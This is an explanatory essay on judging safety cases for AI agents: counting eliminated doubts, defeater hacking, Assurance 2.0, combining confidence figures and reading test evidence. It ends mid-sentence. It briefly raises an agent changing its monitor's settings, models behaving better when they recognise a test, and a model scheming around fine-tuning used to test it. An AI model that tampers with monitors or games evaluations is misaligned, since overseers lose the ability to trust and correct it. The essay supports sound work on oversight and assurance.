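The company has removed three of the five doubts, so the *Baconian probability* of the claim is 3|5 (read "three out of five"). The two broad doubts from step 2 don't count separately, because these five more specific ones have replaced them.

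Goodenough and colleagues worked through a similar example about the keypad of a medical device. The claim was that the markings on the keys were unambiguous, and the evidence was a design review and logs that showed no user errors. They removed four of six doubts, written as 4|6. The two left were that the people who tried the keypad, or the conditions in which they used it, might not have been typical. The coding-agent company is in a similar position, because its evidence is sound within its limits but may not apply to real use.

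### What the count means

A Baconian probability of 3|5 means that three of five doubts have been removed, not that the claim is 60% likely to be true. It can't be reduced like a fraction, because 2|4 leaves two doubts and 1|2 leaves only one.

Goodenough and colleagues show the difference with a small program of four blocks of code. They assume that one block in a thousand contains a glaring error, so the program is about 99.6% likely to be free of such errors before any testing. One test that successfully runs three of the four blocks raises this to 99.9%. The Baconian count, considering only errors in the blocks, goes from 0|4 to 3|4.

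They prefer the count because it explains why the test should make someone more confident. For someone deciding whether to run the program, though, the 99.6% is surely more useful. But it depends on knowing how often blocks of code contain glaring errors, and nobody has a comparable figure for how often the measures around a new kind of agent fail. Without one, a record of what people have and haven't checked may be the best thing available.

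The count also depends on how the author divides up the argument. The four-block program has two possible routes, and the test follows one of them. An author who argued about routes instead of blocks would report 1|2 for the same program and test. Readers therefore can't rank two developers by their counts, because a developer with 18|20 may simply have divided its argument more finely than one with 3|5.

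Extra evidence on a settled point doesn't change the number of doubts removed either. If the doubt is that a system fails more than once in 15,000 tests, 15,000 successful tests remove it, and another 15,000 add nothing. The company would have to make a stronger claim for the extra tests to count.

### Nine small doubts and one large one

Suppose the company starts with ten doubts about its monitor and removes nine minor ones, such as a wrong date in a log file. The remaining doubt is that the agent may be able to change the monitor's settings. The claim then has hardly any support, despite an excellent-sounding count of 9|10. Another company that removed only six of ten doubts might have a much better monitor, if the four that remain are all minor.

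Goodenough and colleagues recognized this problem in 2012, when they wrote that the number should reflect how likely or important each defeater is, but they left the details to later work. A year later they described the total number of doubts as not very interesting and told readers to concentrate on the ones that remain. This advice helps a good deal, because a reader who sees only "9|10" can't tell that the remaining doubt is as alarming as "The agent may be able to change the monitor's settings."

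Weighting doubts by severity helps in deciding which to work on first, and Barrett and colleagues recommend tackling the most significant ones as early as possible. For the final decision, it seems better not to average at all, because there is no agreed way to choose the weights and the developer would usually choose them. If each minor doubt gets a weight of 1 and the grave one gets 20, the company has removed 9 out of 29, which sounds about right, but with a weight of 5 for the grave doubt it has removed 9 out of 14. Any remaining doubt that could make the claim false and lead to serious harm should block the claim, regardless of how many others the company has removed.

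### Padding the list

A company could also raise its 3|5 to 18|20 by adding 15 doubts that it knows it can answer, such as whether the test computers were switched on or whether the engineers could read the results. Nobody would learn anything about the monitor from this. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "defeater hacking" for leaving out, misclassifying or selectively including doubts so that an argument looks stronger than it is.

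Padding works only if readers give credit for every removed doubt, and safety engineers disagree about whether such credit is justified. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) describes one view that removing a doubt just returns the argument to where it was before anyone raised the doubt. It also describes the view that finding and answering the doubt justifies some extra confidence.

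Bayes' rule suggests that both are partly right. Hearing that the computers were on adds nothing, because no informed reader doubted it. A reader who saw a 1% chance that the test had used an old monitor learns almost nothing on hearing that it used the current one. If the same reader saw a 40% chance that the staged cases were too easy, good evidence that they weren't would raise their confidence a lot. Removing a doubt should therefore raise confidence roughly in proportion to how seriously an informed reader took it.

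Looking only at the remaining doubts makes padding useless, since the company still has the same two. But it doesn't prevent omission. If a company quietly deletes its two hardest doubts, it goes from 3|5 to 3|3, which Goodenough and colleagues would call total confidence.

The best way to catch omitted reasons for doubt is to have someone else write part of the list. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a *countercase*, in which a different team argues that the top-level claim is false. That team has the easier job, as attackers do in computer security, because it needs only one strong objection. They warn that a completely independent team might organise its argument so differently that many of its objections miss the original case. For an outside reader this drawback seems acceptable, because irrelevant objections take up some of the developer's time, whereas a missing one could do much more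 harm.

Language models can also suggest doubts, a use that *CoDefeater* (2024) examined in two case studies. In a 2023 study, Shahandashti and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo 22 questions about eliminative argumentation, and two experts gave its answers an average score of 1.4 on a scale from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (incorrect). This shows that the model could answer questions about the method and write sample defeaters, but not that it could find a real flaw that engineers had missed. Newer models are much more capable. However, a company that wants to pad its list could also use a model to write a hundred plausible doubts in a minute.

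### Doubts that nobody raised

The hardest problem is that a company might remove every doubt that it, its reviewers and its language models can find, and still miss an important one.

The doubts that reviewers miss can be ordinary ones. In the hacking exercises that Anthropic disclosed in July, the models were supposed to have no internet access, but they did. Someone reviewing those exercises could have written "unless the environment is connected to the real internet", and a simple check would probably have shown that it was.

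Goodenough and colleagues accept that no list of defeaters will ever be complete. They compare defeaters to hazards, the dangerous situations that engineers list when they design a system. Nobody expects that list to be perfect, but engineers still find it worth making. Under the paper's method, whenever an author argues that a claim holds because all the listed problems are under control, the possibility that the list is incomplete is itself an undercutting defeater. If the company adds this to its five doubts about the monitor, its count becomes 3|6.

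To remove the doubt that its search missed something, the company would need evidence about the search, such as who looked, for how long, and whether new people still find new doubts. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many were caught both times, and software engineers have used the same method to estimate undiscovered bugs. Suppose one team finds 20 doubts, a second team working separately finds 15, and 12 are on both lists. The estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 12, or 25. The teams have found 23 between them, so about two are probably missing. If they had only five doubts in common, the estimate would be 60, with 30 still missing.

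This estimate is probably too low, because both teams will tend to find the easy doubts and miss the hard ones. But a small overlap is a clear sign that many doubts remain to be found. Developers could publish such a figure without revealing any of the doubts.

### Recording doubts so that others can check them

Outsiders can judge a list of doubts much better if they know where each one came from and why the company considers it settled. Gohar and colleagues reviewed 46 papers and drew up 16 criteria for documenting a defeater. They grouped the criteria under five themes and turned them into a standard form called a Defeater Card. The right-hand column below shows what the coding-agent company might write about its concern that the staged misconduct was too easy to spot.

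| Theme | What to record | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance (3 criteria) | How someone found the doubt; what prompted it; the version and stage of the system | A tester raised it after the March exercise, on version 2 of the monitor, because all 200 cases looked crude. |
| Auditability (2) | The contributors' expertise; a trail of their inputs and challenges | Two security testers contributed, and their comments are on file. |
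| Justification and scope (5) | Reasons for raising or dismissing the doubt; assumptions behind it; severity and likelihood; operating conditions; affected component | High severity, because the 95% figure depends on this test. It assumes that a misbehaving agent might be subtle, and concerns the monitor during unattended work. |
| Mitigation (4) | The remedy and its limits; what would prompt another look; remaining risk; how reliable the remedy is | Outside testers will write 100 harder cases and repeat them after each model update. Very subtle misconduct may still get through, and nobody knows how realistic the new cases are. |
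| Dialogue (2) | Challenges and replies; current status and how the team decided on it | Engineers objected that past incidents were crude too. The reviewers were not convinced. Open. |

Filling in a card can expose assumptions that the original argument left unstated. In one of the paper's examples, the safety argument for a drone assumed that combining several sensors made its detection of nearby aircraft more reliable. The card records that combining badly calibrated sensors can amplify their errors. A company with two monitors for its agent should similarly check whether both miss the same things, as they may well do if they are built on the same model.

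The cards would help with the grave doubt and the padded list, because a reader could sort them by severity, see who raised each doubt, and skip the trivial ones. However, the company fills in the severity field itself, and a doubt that nobody wrote down would have no card. Gohar and colleagues acknowledge that the risk of hacking remains, and suggest formal criteria for completeness, automatic collection of doubts from logs and past failures, and third-party assessment.

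The evidence for the cards is still thin. The form has been tried on the drone and on a molecular program (a computation that runs on strands of DNA), and 12 more cards from seven safety-critical systems have been published. User studies are left to future work, so it isn't known whether reviewers who have the cards catch more problems than those who don't, though this would be inexpensive to test.

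### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby start with an ordinary safety case, which argues that the system is safe, and add a systematic search for reasons the argument might fail. They aim for what they call indefeasible confidence, which requires that the case's author has dealt with every known doubt and that no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Other doubts may remain, but only if the author has examined and consciously accepted them.

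*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) marks each claim in a case as true, false or unsupported. An open doubt makes the claim it concerns unsupported, along with every claim that depends on that claim. The coding-agent company has two open doubts about its monitor, so its sub-claim about monitoring is unsupported, and so is its top-level claim that the agent will cause no serious unauthorised harm for six months. The top-level claim of the company with 9|10 is also unsupported.

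The framework is also stricter about evidence, which it assesses by the likelihood ratio, the same comparison that determines how much a developer's bare statement is worth. Bloomfield and Rushby apply it to a report that a system "passed N tests". Almost any system will eventually pass N tests if nobody counts the failures, so the report does little to separate reliable systems from unreliable ones. The developer should report that the system passed N tests in a row and had no other failures. The coding-agent company's 190 successes likewise mean much more if the company fixed the number of staged cases at 200 in advance.

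Sometimes the search for doubts shows that the claim was too vague. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of an electrician who argues that a new light is OK because the bulb, switch and wiring all work. Somebody objects that they may work now but fail next week. The electrician can't dismiss this objection, and has to decide what "OK" was supposed to mean and extend the argument to cover it.

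The all-or-nothing standard has clear advantages over the Baconian count for deciding whether to deploy an agent. A developer can't make up for an unresolved grave doubt by resolving nine trivial ones, and it gains nothing by padding the list with trivial doubts. But the standard doesn't distinguish a nearly finished case from one the developer has barely begun, so the count (or better, the list) is more useful for tracking progress. Barrett and colleagues, who apply Assurance 2.0 to frontier AI, also use an all-or-nothing standard, treating a safety case as incomplete until its authors have dismissed or accepted every potential defeater.

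The weakness of this standard is that someone has to judge which doubts are "credible". Engineers have had decades to learn which worries about a nuclear reactor are credible, but nobody has that experience with AI agents. A developer under pressure to launch may decide too quickly that a worry is far-fetched. A few years ago, many people might have said that about the suspicion that a model behaves better when it recognises a test. How strict the standard is depends on who applies it, which is another reason for outsiders to have a say in which doubts count.

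Opinions also differ on whether the final document should include the doubts. Bloomfield and colleagues quote a colleague, Shankar: "an assurance argument is a brief, not a debate". In their own approach, the finished case must stand without its refuted doubts, though the software can keep them as commentary and show or hide them. A regulator who can question the developer's staff might manage with the argument alone, but most readers of an AI developer's risk report can't question anyone, so the rejected objections may be the most informative part for them.

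### What safety engineers do in practice

Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had worked on real safety cases, mostly in industries such as cars, aviation, defence and rail. They averaged 16 years of experience in this work. All 19 relied on review by colleagues or independent reviewers, 12 had used defeaters, and nine had used checklists. Only two had applied a numerical method of assessing confidence to a real system.

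The figure for defeaters is probably higher than it would be across the whole profession, because the researchers recruited people through their own professional networks and Diemert had already published work on eliminative argumentation. The paper also doesn't list AI development among the industries where the participants had worked. Still, the interviews show that some practitioners use the method.

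One participant's company had already written a safety case for each of several product releases when it tried searching for doubts. The team found about 25 problems it had not seen before, and could not easily fix about 12 of them. This is one person's recollection about one company, with no comparison group, and any fresh look might have found some of the same problems. But none of the problems had been identified in the earlier safety cases for the same product, as Leveson's objection would lead one to expect.

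Participants' most common complaint about checking confidence by any method was the extra work, which 13 of them mentioned. An industrial safety case can contain around 500 separate elements. Twelve participants said there was too little practical guidance. With defeaters in particular, they found it hard to know when to stop. Some worried that leaving resolved doubts in the document would invite unfair criticism from readers who didn't know the method. They also said that an author can reword many ordinary claims as defeaters, which may make a case look more thoroughly tested than it is.

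Only six of the 19 said they had used the results of a confidence assessment to help decide whether to deploy a system, while 14 had used them to communicate with managers and other interested people. An AI developer could likewise keep a thorough list of doubts that has no influence on its launch date. A reader should therefore ask whether any doubt on the list has ever delayed a release or changed a product.

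BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system for safety-critical machines, satisfied auditors with six conventional safety cases between 2010 and 2016, then used the eliminative method for its 2018 certification. The company says the approach seems to make a safety case more honest, which may not suit anyone trying to get an inadequate product certified. Developers with weak safety measures have the most to lose from a thorough search for doubts, so they are the least likely to do one unless a customer or regulator insists.

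## Putting a number on confidence

An engineer can work from a list of open doubts, but an executive who has to approve a launch usually wants to know how likely the safety claim is to be true. A Baconian count doesn't provide that probability. Since the 1990s, researchers have proposed calculating it by giving each part of a safety case a probability and combining these into one figure for the top-level claim. The arithmetic is simple, but it is much harder to know where the starting figures should come from and whether anyone should act on the result.

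### How doubts add up

The company with the coding agent rests its claim on five sub-claims, and all five have to be true. Suppose a reader is 95% confident in each. If the sub-claims are independent, so that learning the truth about one wouldn't change the reader's view of the others, the reader can multiply the five figures. This is the *product rule*, and it gives

$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77$$

A reader who doesn't want to assume independence can use the *sum of doubts*. Each sub-claim carries 5% doubt, so the five together carry at most 25%, and confidence in the whole is at least 75%. For $n$ parts with confidences $c_1, \dots, c_n$, the bound is

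$$P(\text{all true}) \ge 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{n} (1 - c_i)$$

The bound holds however the sub-claims depend on one another. Confidence in the whole case falls to 75% only if no two sub-claims could fail together. If all five could only fail together, it is 95%. The company's case probably lies between the two, because unrepresentative tests would make its figures for both detection and response unreliable.

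To reach 95% confidence in the whole claim, each of the five parts needs about 99%, by either rule. Barrett and colleagues did the same calculation for their seven-day claim about detecting a new cyberattack and taking the AI offline. That small piece of argument depends on three uncertain pieces of evidence and four uncertain assumptions, and each of the seven needs 99.3% for the overall confidence to reach 95%. With lower illustrative figures, including 60%, 90% and 80% for the three pieces of evidence, the product rule gave about 20% and the sum of doubts gave a lower bound of zero.

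| Uncertain parts | Overall confidence at 95% each (product) | Lower bound at 95% each (sum of doubts) | Needed in each part for 95% overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 75% | 99.0% |
| 7 | 70% | 65% | 99.3% |
| 20 | 36% | 0% | 99.7% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0% | 99.95% |

A full safety case can easily have more than 20 uncertain parts. Some concern the future, such as whether executives would switch off a profitable system if the emergency protocol required it. It is hard to see how anyone could be 99.7% sure that they would.

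Both rules also penalise thoroughness. If the company replaces one vague sub-claim with four precise ones and admits a little doubt about each, its argument improves but its score may well fall. Bloomfield and Rushby originally proposed the two rules for Assurance 2.0, but in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025) they no longer recommend either for general use, because the figure for the top-level claim always came out very low and hardly depended on what the argument was.

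Their new method starts with how the sub-claims relate to each other. If each one covers a separate portion of the risk, they average the confidence levels, weighted by the size of each portion. For example, if one hazard accounts for 60% of the risk, a second for 30% and everything else for 10%, and confidence in the three sub-claims is 90%, 95% and 80%, the average is 90.5%. If each step depends on the one before, they multiply the confidence in each step, given that the earlier steps succeeded. They reworked the seven-day example and decided that it was of this second type, so the product rule, which gives about 22%, had been right.

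A claim about control measures is also mostly of the second type, because the monitor has to see the misconduct and flag it, and then someone has to act in time. The newer method therefore raises the coding-agent company's 77% only slightly.

### A panel of language models

Many of the starting figures have to come from judgement because there is no data for them. Barrett and colleagues tried getting these judgements from language models. They adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Their panel was 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, each playing one of 40 roles, such as a macroeconomist or a policy analyst. A session ended when the standard deviation of the estimates was below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds.

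The researchers first tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning its stated probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. The researchers then asked it how likely each of eight published doubts about a cyber-misuse safety case was to hold up. Seven of the answers fell between 62% and 73%. The eighth doubt, that a model might scheme its way around the fine-tuning used to test it, got 19%. Across ten runs of the whole procedure, the answers for each doubt had a standard deviation of 4 to 7 percentage points.

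Repeatability is useful because an outsider can run the same panel and check that the company reported its output honestly. But a stable answer may still be wrong. Fifty copies of one model share training data and blind spots, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 50 people who know different things. Success on Metaculus also doesn't automatically carry over. Those questions had answers, but nobody will ever publish the answer to whether evaluators "may bias tasks under pressure", so the panel's calibration on doubts like that one can't be checked. And because the seven figures are nearly equal, they give a safety team little idea of which doubt to investigate first.

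The panel also differed most from the human forecasters on complex, fast-changing political and organisational questions. Whether a company would follow its own shutdown protocol looks like one of those questions. GPT-4o-mini is a small and very old model. Current models would presumably forecast better, but they would still have no track record on questions about safety cases. Barrett and colleagues suggest combining models with human experts.

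### A second line of argument

A developer can reduce this doubt by offering two separate arguments for the same claim, each sufficient on its own. If a reader has 10% doubt about each, and the two are independent, the chance that both fail is 10% of 10%, or 1%. Safety engineers call this a *multi-legged argument*. In 2003, Robin Bloomfield and Bev Littlewood analysed how using diverse arguments affects confidence. In 2007, Littlewood and David Wright modelled a case with one leg based on testing and another on formal verification, which is mathematical proof about the software.

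The gain depends on the legs having little in common. Suppose both rely on the assumption that the agent behaves in tests as it does in real work, and the reader has 5% doubt about that. The combined doubt is then at least 5%, however many legs relying on that assumption are added. (If the 5% is part of the 10% doubt about each leg, the combined doubt for two legs is about 5.3%.) In a chain of sub-claims, by contrast, shared causes of failure reduce the combined doubt, because when failures coincide there are fewer cases in which at least one sub-claim fails.

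The coding-agent company could take advantage of this by rearranging its five sub-claims into two legs. The first leg would be that the agent couldn't do serious damage even if nobody were watching, because its permissions exclude every sensitive system. The second would rely on the other four sub-claims to show that monitoring and staff would stop serious harm even if the permissions failed to exclude one. At 95% confidence in each sub-claim, the first leg has 5% doubt and the second about 19%. If the legs are independent, the combined doubt is just under 1%, so the company's confidence rises from 77% to 99% without any new tests.

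To justify that figure, the company would have to show that each leg is enough without the other, which is a stronger claim than it made before, and that the legs don't share a weakness. If its only evidence that the permissions hold comes from tests in the same environment as the monitor's, both legs depend on the sub-claim that the tests represent the agent as deployed. Confidence then drops to about 94%. That is still much higher than 77%, but nearly all the remaining doubt comes from that sub-claim.

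Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of software that should contain no unreachable code (leftover code that never runs in normal use). A reader is 95% confident of this from testing and 90% confident from static analysis, which examines the code without running it. If the two methods are independent, together they give 99.5%. But the reader is only 90% confident that they are adequate and independent, so Bloomfield and Rushby multiply 99.5% by 90% and get 89.5%. This seems too low, because testing alone gives 95%, and would still do so if the two methods overlapped completely. A reader unsure about independence can use the confidence from the stronger method as a floor, which is also what Bloomfield and Rushby's formula gives for complete overlap.

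The independence assumption matters more when the legs are weak. With 49% confidence in each of two legs, combined confidence is 74% if they are independent, but without that assumption it could be anywhere from 49% to 98%, depending on how much they overlap.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

All these calculations assume that the argument itself is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, considered what happens when it might not be. If $X$ is the catastrophe and $A$ is the event that the argument is sound, then

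$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

A report that puts the risk at one in a million gives only the first factor, the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. This is the same weighted sum as the earlier one for a reader who is 90% confident in a developer's claim, but it matters most when the claimed risk is tiny. Suppose the argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 1 in 1,000 if it were:

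$$0.99 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} + 0.01 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} \approx \frac{11}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

The true figure is about 11 times the claimed one, and ten of the 11 parts come from the possibility of a flaw.

A 1% chance of a flaw isn't pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results had errors, mostly from rounding and copying. In hospitals, where a mistake can kill someone, roughly 1 to 2% of drug doses are wrong.

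Their main test case is the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, but their clearest example of a flawed safety argument comes from an earlier collider at Brookhaven in the United States. Brookhaven's safety report relied on an analysis that put the risk of creating a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion per year. The analysis took about 30 steps. Even with a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step, the chance of a mistake somewhere would be 0.3%, over a million times the calculated risk. The analysis did contain a mistake. It relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had never destroyed the Earth, but anyone able to observe this must live on a planet that survived. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out. Their corrected estimate of the risk was lower than the original, so this flaw turned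 out to be harmless.

"Probing the Improbable" sorts flaws in a risk estimate by whether they are in the theory, the model or the calculations. For the coding agent's monitor, a calculation error would be a bug in the scoring script. A model error would be staged misconduct that doesn't resemble the real kind. A theory error would be a more basic mistake, such as assuming that serious misconduct always leaves a trace in the records the monitor reads. Rechecking the figures would catch only the calculation error. The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test is an example of a model error. Its designers understood the physics but expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

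If a claimed risk is one in a million, a flaw in the argument could mean that the true risk is lower or higher, but there is far more room for it to be higher. Ord and colleagues deny that the method would forbid everything just because every argument might be flawed. They reply that independent arguments shrink the doubt, and that a small remaining doubt is acceptable if the stakes are low enough. They also apply the method to their own paper. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should take safety reports at face value, a reported risk of one in a billion that they would have revised to one in a million still becomes about one in ten million.

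AI developers mostly publish words like "low" instead of figures, so a reader can't put their claims straight into the formula but can still use it to work out what to ask. The least known quantity is usually the risk if the argument is wrong. For an agent, that risk depends on what its permissions would let it do if nobody stopped it.

### The case against the numbers

The best-known criticism of calculated confidence came from NASA. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016; shorter journal version, 2017) examined 12 techniques. Five used Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how probabilities depend on one another. Six used theories of evidence that treat uncertainty separately from disbelief, and one used weighted averages. Graydon and Holloway found examples of implausible answers from nine of the 12. They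 had no suitable worked example to build on for the other three, so the lack of a counterexample doesn't show that those techniques are reliable.

In one type of counterexample, many methods give the top-level claim a high score even though one of its 20 sub-claims has almost no support, because the other 19 have strong support. In another, the score depends on how the author divided the argument. Two sub-claims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but splitting the first into ten smaller ones at 95% each raises the average to 90.9%. A company could split sub-claims this way to make its argument look better, much as it could pad a list of doubts.

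One example is an argument that a system is safe because engineers have dealt with every hazard on a list. With 85% confidence that the list was complete, one method gave 89.5% confidence that the system was safe. With only 0.01% confidence, meaning the list had almost certainly missed a hazard, the method still gave 86.4%.

Graydon and Holloway also looked for evidence that the techniques work, and found very little. Most proposals offered one illustrative example with a plausible result, and only two came with any empirical assessment. In one, 31 master's students rated the strength of arguments on a five-point scale. When the same student rated the same conclusion twice, the ratings typically differed by 0.6 to 1.0 points. In the other, 21 safety experts watched a presentation, and 13 agreed that the method would make assessments more accurate. Neither study shows that a method gives correct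 figures, and the first suggests that the ratings used as inputs are unreliable.

Practitioners seem to share these doubts. Of the 19 safety specialists whom Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed, 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and one viewed them positively. Several doubted that anyone could reduce a nuanced judgement to a number.

Readers may also take the result too seriously. Diemert and Weber (2025), in *Certus*, ask why a confidence of 0.93 should be acceptable when 0.92 isn't, and warn that a non-expert may read 0.93 as a 7% chance that the system fails. The 7% is doubt about whether the claim is true, and a false claim doesn't always lead to an accident. Bloomfield and Rushby, who favour some use of numbers, cite the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers were seriously worried about how the rubber seals would behave in the cold, while managers relied on numerical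 risk estimates that understated how much was unknown.

Words can mislead too. Before the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs, people interpreted a written assessment of a "fair chance" differently, which Bloomfield and Rushby say contributed to the failure. Similarly, when an AI developer calls a risk "very low", one reader may take that to mean 5% and another one in a million. Someone who objects to 0.93 as falsely precise should probably object to this ambiguity as well.

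### Replies and newer methods

Bloomfield and Rushby answer the counterexamples mainly by allowing a calculation only after reviewers have judged every step sound and dealt with every serious doubt. An almost unsupported sub-claim would fail that review, so it would never be averaged with 19 good ones. They also multiply by confidence in the assumption that the list of hazards is complete, which lowers the implausible 86.4% to 0.009%. They consider the example of splitting one sub-claim into ten contrived, because a tenth of the evidence would deserve less confidence than the whole.

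The first two replies work well for extreme cases. A sub-claim at 0.01% obviously fails review, but generous reviewers might pass one at 70%, and the average could then hide it. The third reply relies on the assessor marking down each of the ten pieces, and a developer assessing its own product has a reason not to. Graydon and Holloway had also asked for controlled experiments or historical studies, and recalculating their examples doesn't replace either.

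In Certus, the system that Diemert and Weber propose, an assessor describes confidence in a piece of evidence as "high" or "very low" instead of giving an exact number. The software treats each term as a range with blurred edges. In their illustration, values from 0.6 to 0.8 definitely count as high, and values from 0.5 to 0.6 or from 0.8 to 0.9 count partly. The assessor also writes the rules for combining these terms, for example that confidence in a claim is "low" if confidence in any of its evidence is "low". A manager can read such a rule and disagree with it, which is harder to do with a Bayesian network.

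Certus also has a built-in rule that averages the ratings. Under it, 19 pieces of evidence rated "very high" and one rated "very low" would average to "high", so a bad result can again be hidden if the author picks this rule. A reader should look for the rule that bases the overall rating on the weakest part. Diemert and Weber demonstrate the language on an automotive example, but whether it leads to better decisions remains to be tested.

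Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, deal with another weakness of a single number, which is that 50% could mean evenly balanced evidence or no evidence at all. They use subjective logic, which divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty that add up to 1. With $r$ favourable and $s$ unfavourable observations, the usual formulas for a yes-or-no claim are

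$$\text{belief} = \frac{r}{r+s+2}, \quad \text{disbelief} = \frac{s}{r+s+2}, \quad \text{uncertainty} = \frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

The monitor that flagged 190 of 200 staged cases gets about 94% belief, 5% disbelief and 1% uncertainty. If it had flagged 19 of 20, the success rate would be the same, but belief would be 86% and uncertainty 9%. With no tests, uncertainty is 100%.

That 1% accounts only for the number of tests, not for the possibility that the staged cases were too easy. Herd and colleagues handle this by requiring a separate opinion on each step from evidence to claim, so an assessor has to write down how far the test results apply to real misconduct. That figure may be a guess, but reviewers can at least see it. Bloomfield and Rushby think methods of this kind suit weighing evidence but fit poorly with the logical steps above it.

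The strongest defence of these calculations is that they show where the coding-agent company should spend its time, even if the final number is wrong. Suppose a reader's confidence in the company's five sub-claims is 99%, 99%, 95%, 90% and 70%, with the lowest figure for the claim that the tests represent the agent as deployed. The product is 59%. Raising one of the 99s to certainty adds less than one point, while raising the 70% to 90% adds about 17.

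Bloomfield and Rushby give a more detailed illustration with a Bayesian network for software testing. In their model, a faulty system passes its tests 33% of the time. The main cause is the test oracle, which decides whether each test result counts as a pass. Checking first that the specification is suitable for testing cuts the figure to 13%. They acknowledge that the probabilities were "plucked from the air" and say that the relationships between the figures matter more than the figures themselves. The original argument had assumed that the oracle was correct, and they found this weakness by modelling the oracle.

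Barrett and colleagues similarly found it very hard to get credible numbers, but thought that trying to get them improved the safety case. The attempt can also usefully show that it is too early to calculate a number. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines a safety case for "RobotCorp" and judges it too immature to produce any confidence figure under Assurance 2.0. The case had borrowed an inability argument from Google DeepMind as extra support. Researchers who weighed the evidence for that argument found that it only weakly confirmed the stronger claims, such as that the model lacked the stealth of a top human expert.

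### How much confidence is enough

How much confidence is enough depends on the *criticality* of the deployment, meaning how bad the possible harm is, how likely it is and how hard it would be to contain. A confidence of 90% may be plenty for an agent that sorts meeting notes but far too little for one that can change a hospital's records.

Ord's formula gives a rough way to turn this into a requirement. Let $q$ be the risk if the claim is wrong and $t$ the most risk the reader will tolerate. Ignoring the claimed risk itself, which is usually small by comparison, the reader needs a confidence of at least

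$$c = 1 - \frac{t}{q}$$

In the earlier example, the coding agent had a 5% chance of causing serious unauthorised harm in six months if the company's claim was wrong. A reader who tolerates a 0.5% risk needs 90% confidence in the claim. One who tolerates only 0.05% needs 99%, or about 99.8% in each of the five sub-claims. If the risk would be 0.4% even with useless safeguards, the first reader needs no confidence in them.

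Older industries seldom calculate the requirement this way. They grade the danger and then prescribe how much work the developer has to do. The standard for car electronics, ISO 26262, grades each hazardous event on three scales:

- *Severity* runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, life-threatening or fatal injuries.
- *Exposure* runs from E0 to E4, and is how often a car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous.
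- *Controllability* runs from C0 to C3, and is how well the driver or others could avoid the harm. At C3 they mostly couldn't.

Engineers look up the combination in a table to get a level from A to D, where D demands the most rigorous work. A fault gets level D if it could kill (S3) in an everyday driving situation (E4) with little chance for the driver to react (C3). The same fault would get level C if most drivers could cope with it (C2), or level B if it were still hard to control but dangerous only in uncommon situations (E2). Below level A, ordinary quality management is enough.

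Aircraft software has a similar system. Rushby (2017) lists 71 objectives that developers must meet for the most critical software, then 69, 62 and 26 for the three levels below. The number that must be checked independently, by someone other than the author, falls much faster, from 33 to 21, 8 and 5. The top two levels therefore differ mainly in who does the checking.

No agreed scale of this kind exists for frontier AI. Barrett and colleagues point to Anthropic's AI Safety Levels as a measure of criticality, but those are one company's categories, and they depend more on the model than on what a particular deployment allows it to do. The same model might draft emails for one customer and administer servers for another.

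The three car scales would apply to agents fairly naturally, but controllability could be misrated. In a car, controllability depends on people reacting to the fault, and engineers rate it without counting the safety mechanism they are about to design. A company might rate its agent as easy to control because it has a monitor, and then demand less evidence that the monitor works. To avoid this circular reasoning, the company would have to rate controllability as if the monitor and any other safety measures being assessed weren't there.

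High criticality also makes the inputs harder to estimate. Five sub-claims at 99.8% give 99% overall, and five at 98% give 90%. Probably no expert, human or language model, can tell 99.8% from 98% by judgement. For this reason, Bloomfield and Rushby have advised using such probabilities mainly for less critical systems. A company whose agent needs 99% confidence may find it easier to change the agent than to improve the argument. If it removed enough of the agent's permissions to cut the risk of serious harm when everything else failed from 5% to 0.5%, the stricter reader would need only 90% confidence in the rest.

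## What clean test results show about the deployed agent

Most of the coding-agent company's evidence comes from tests. Suppose that, besides staging 200 cases for its monitor, it ran the agent through 1,000 trial tasks and saw no serious unauthorised action. This result should raise a reader's confidence more if an unsafe agent would have been unlikely to produce it and if the trials closely resembled the agent's real work.

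### Weight of evidence

The likelihood ratio, which measured how much a developer's bare statement is worth, works for test results too: it is how much likelier the result is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bloomfield and Rushby trace this way of judging evidence to the wartime codebreaking of Alan Turing and I. J. Good. For evidence $e$ and claim $c$, Good's *weight of evidence* was the logarithm of the ratio:

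$$\log \frac{P(e \mid c)}{P(e \mid \text{not } c)}$$

The logarithm is convenient because the weights of independent pieces of evidence simply add up. Philosophers have since proposed many other *confirmation measures*. A popular one, by Kemeny and Oppenheim, is

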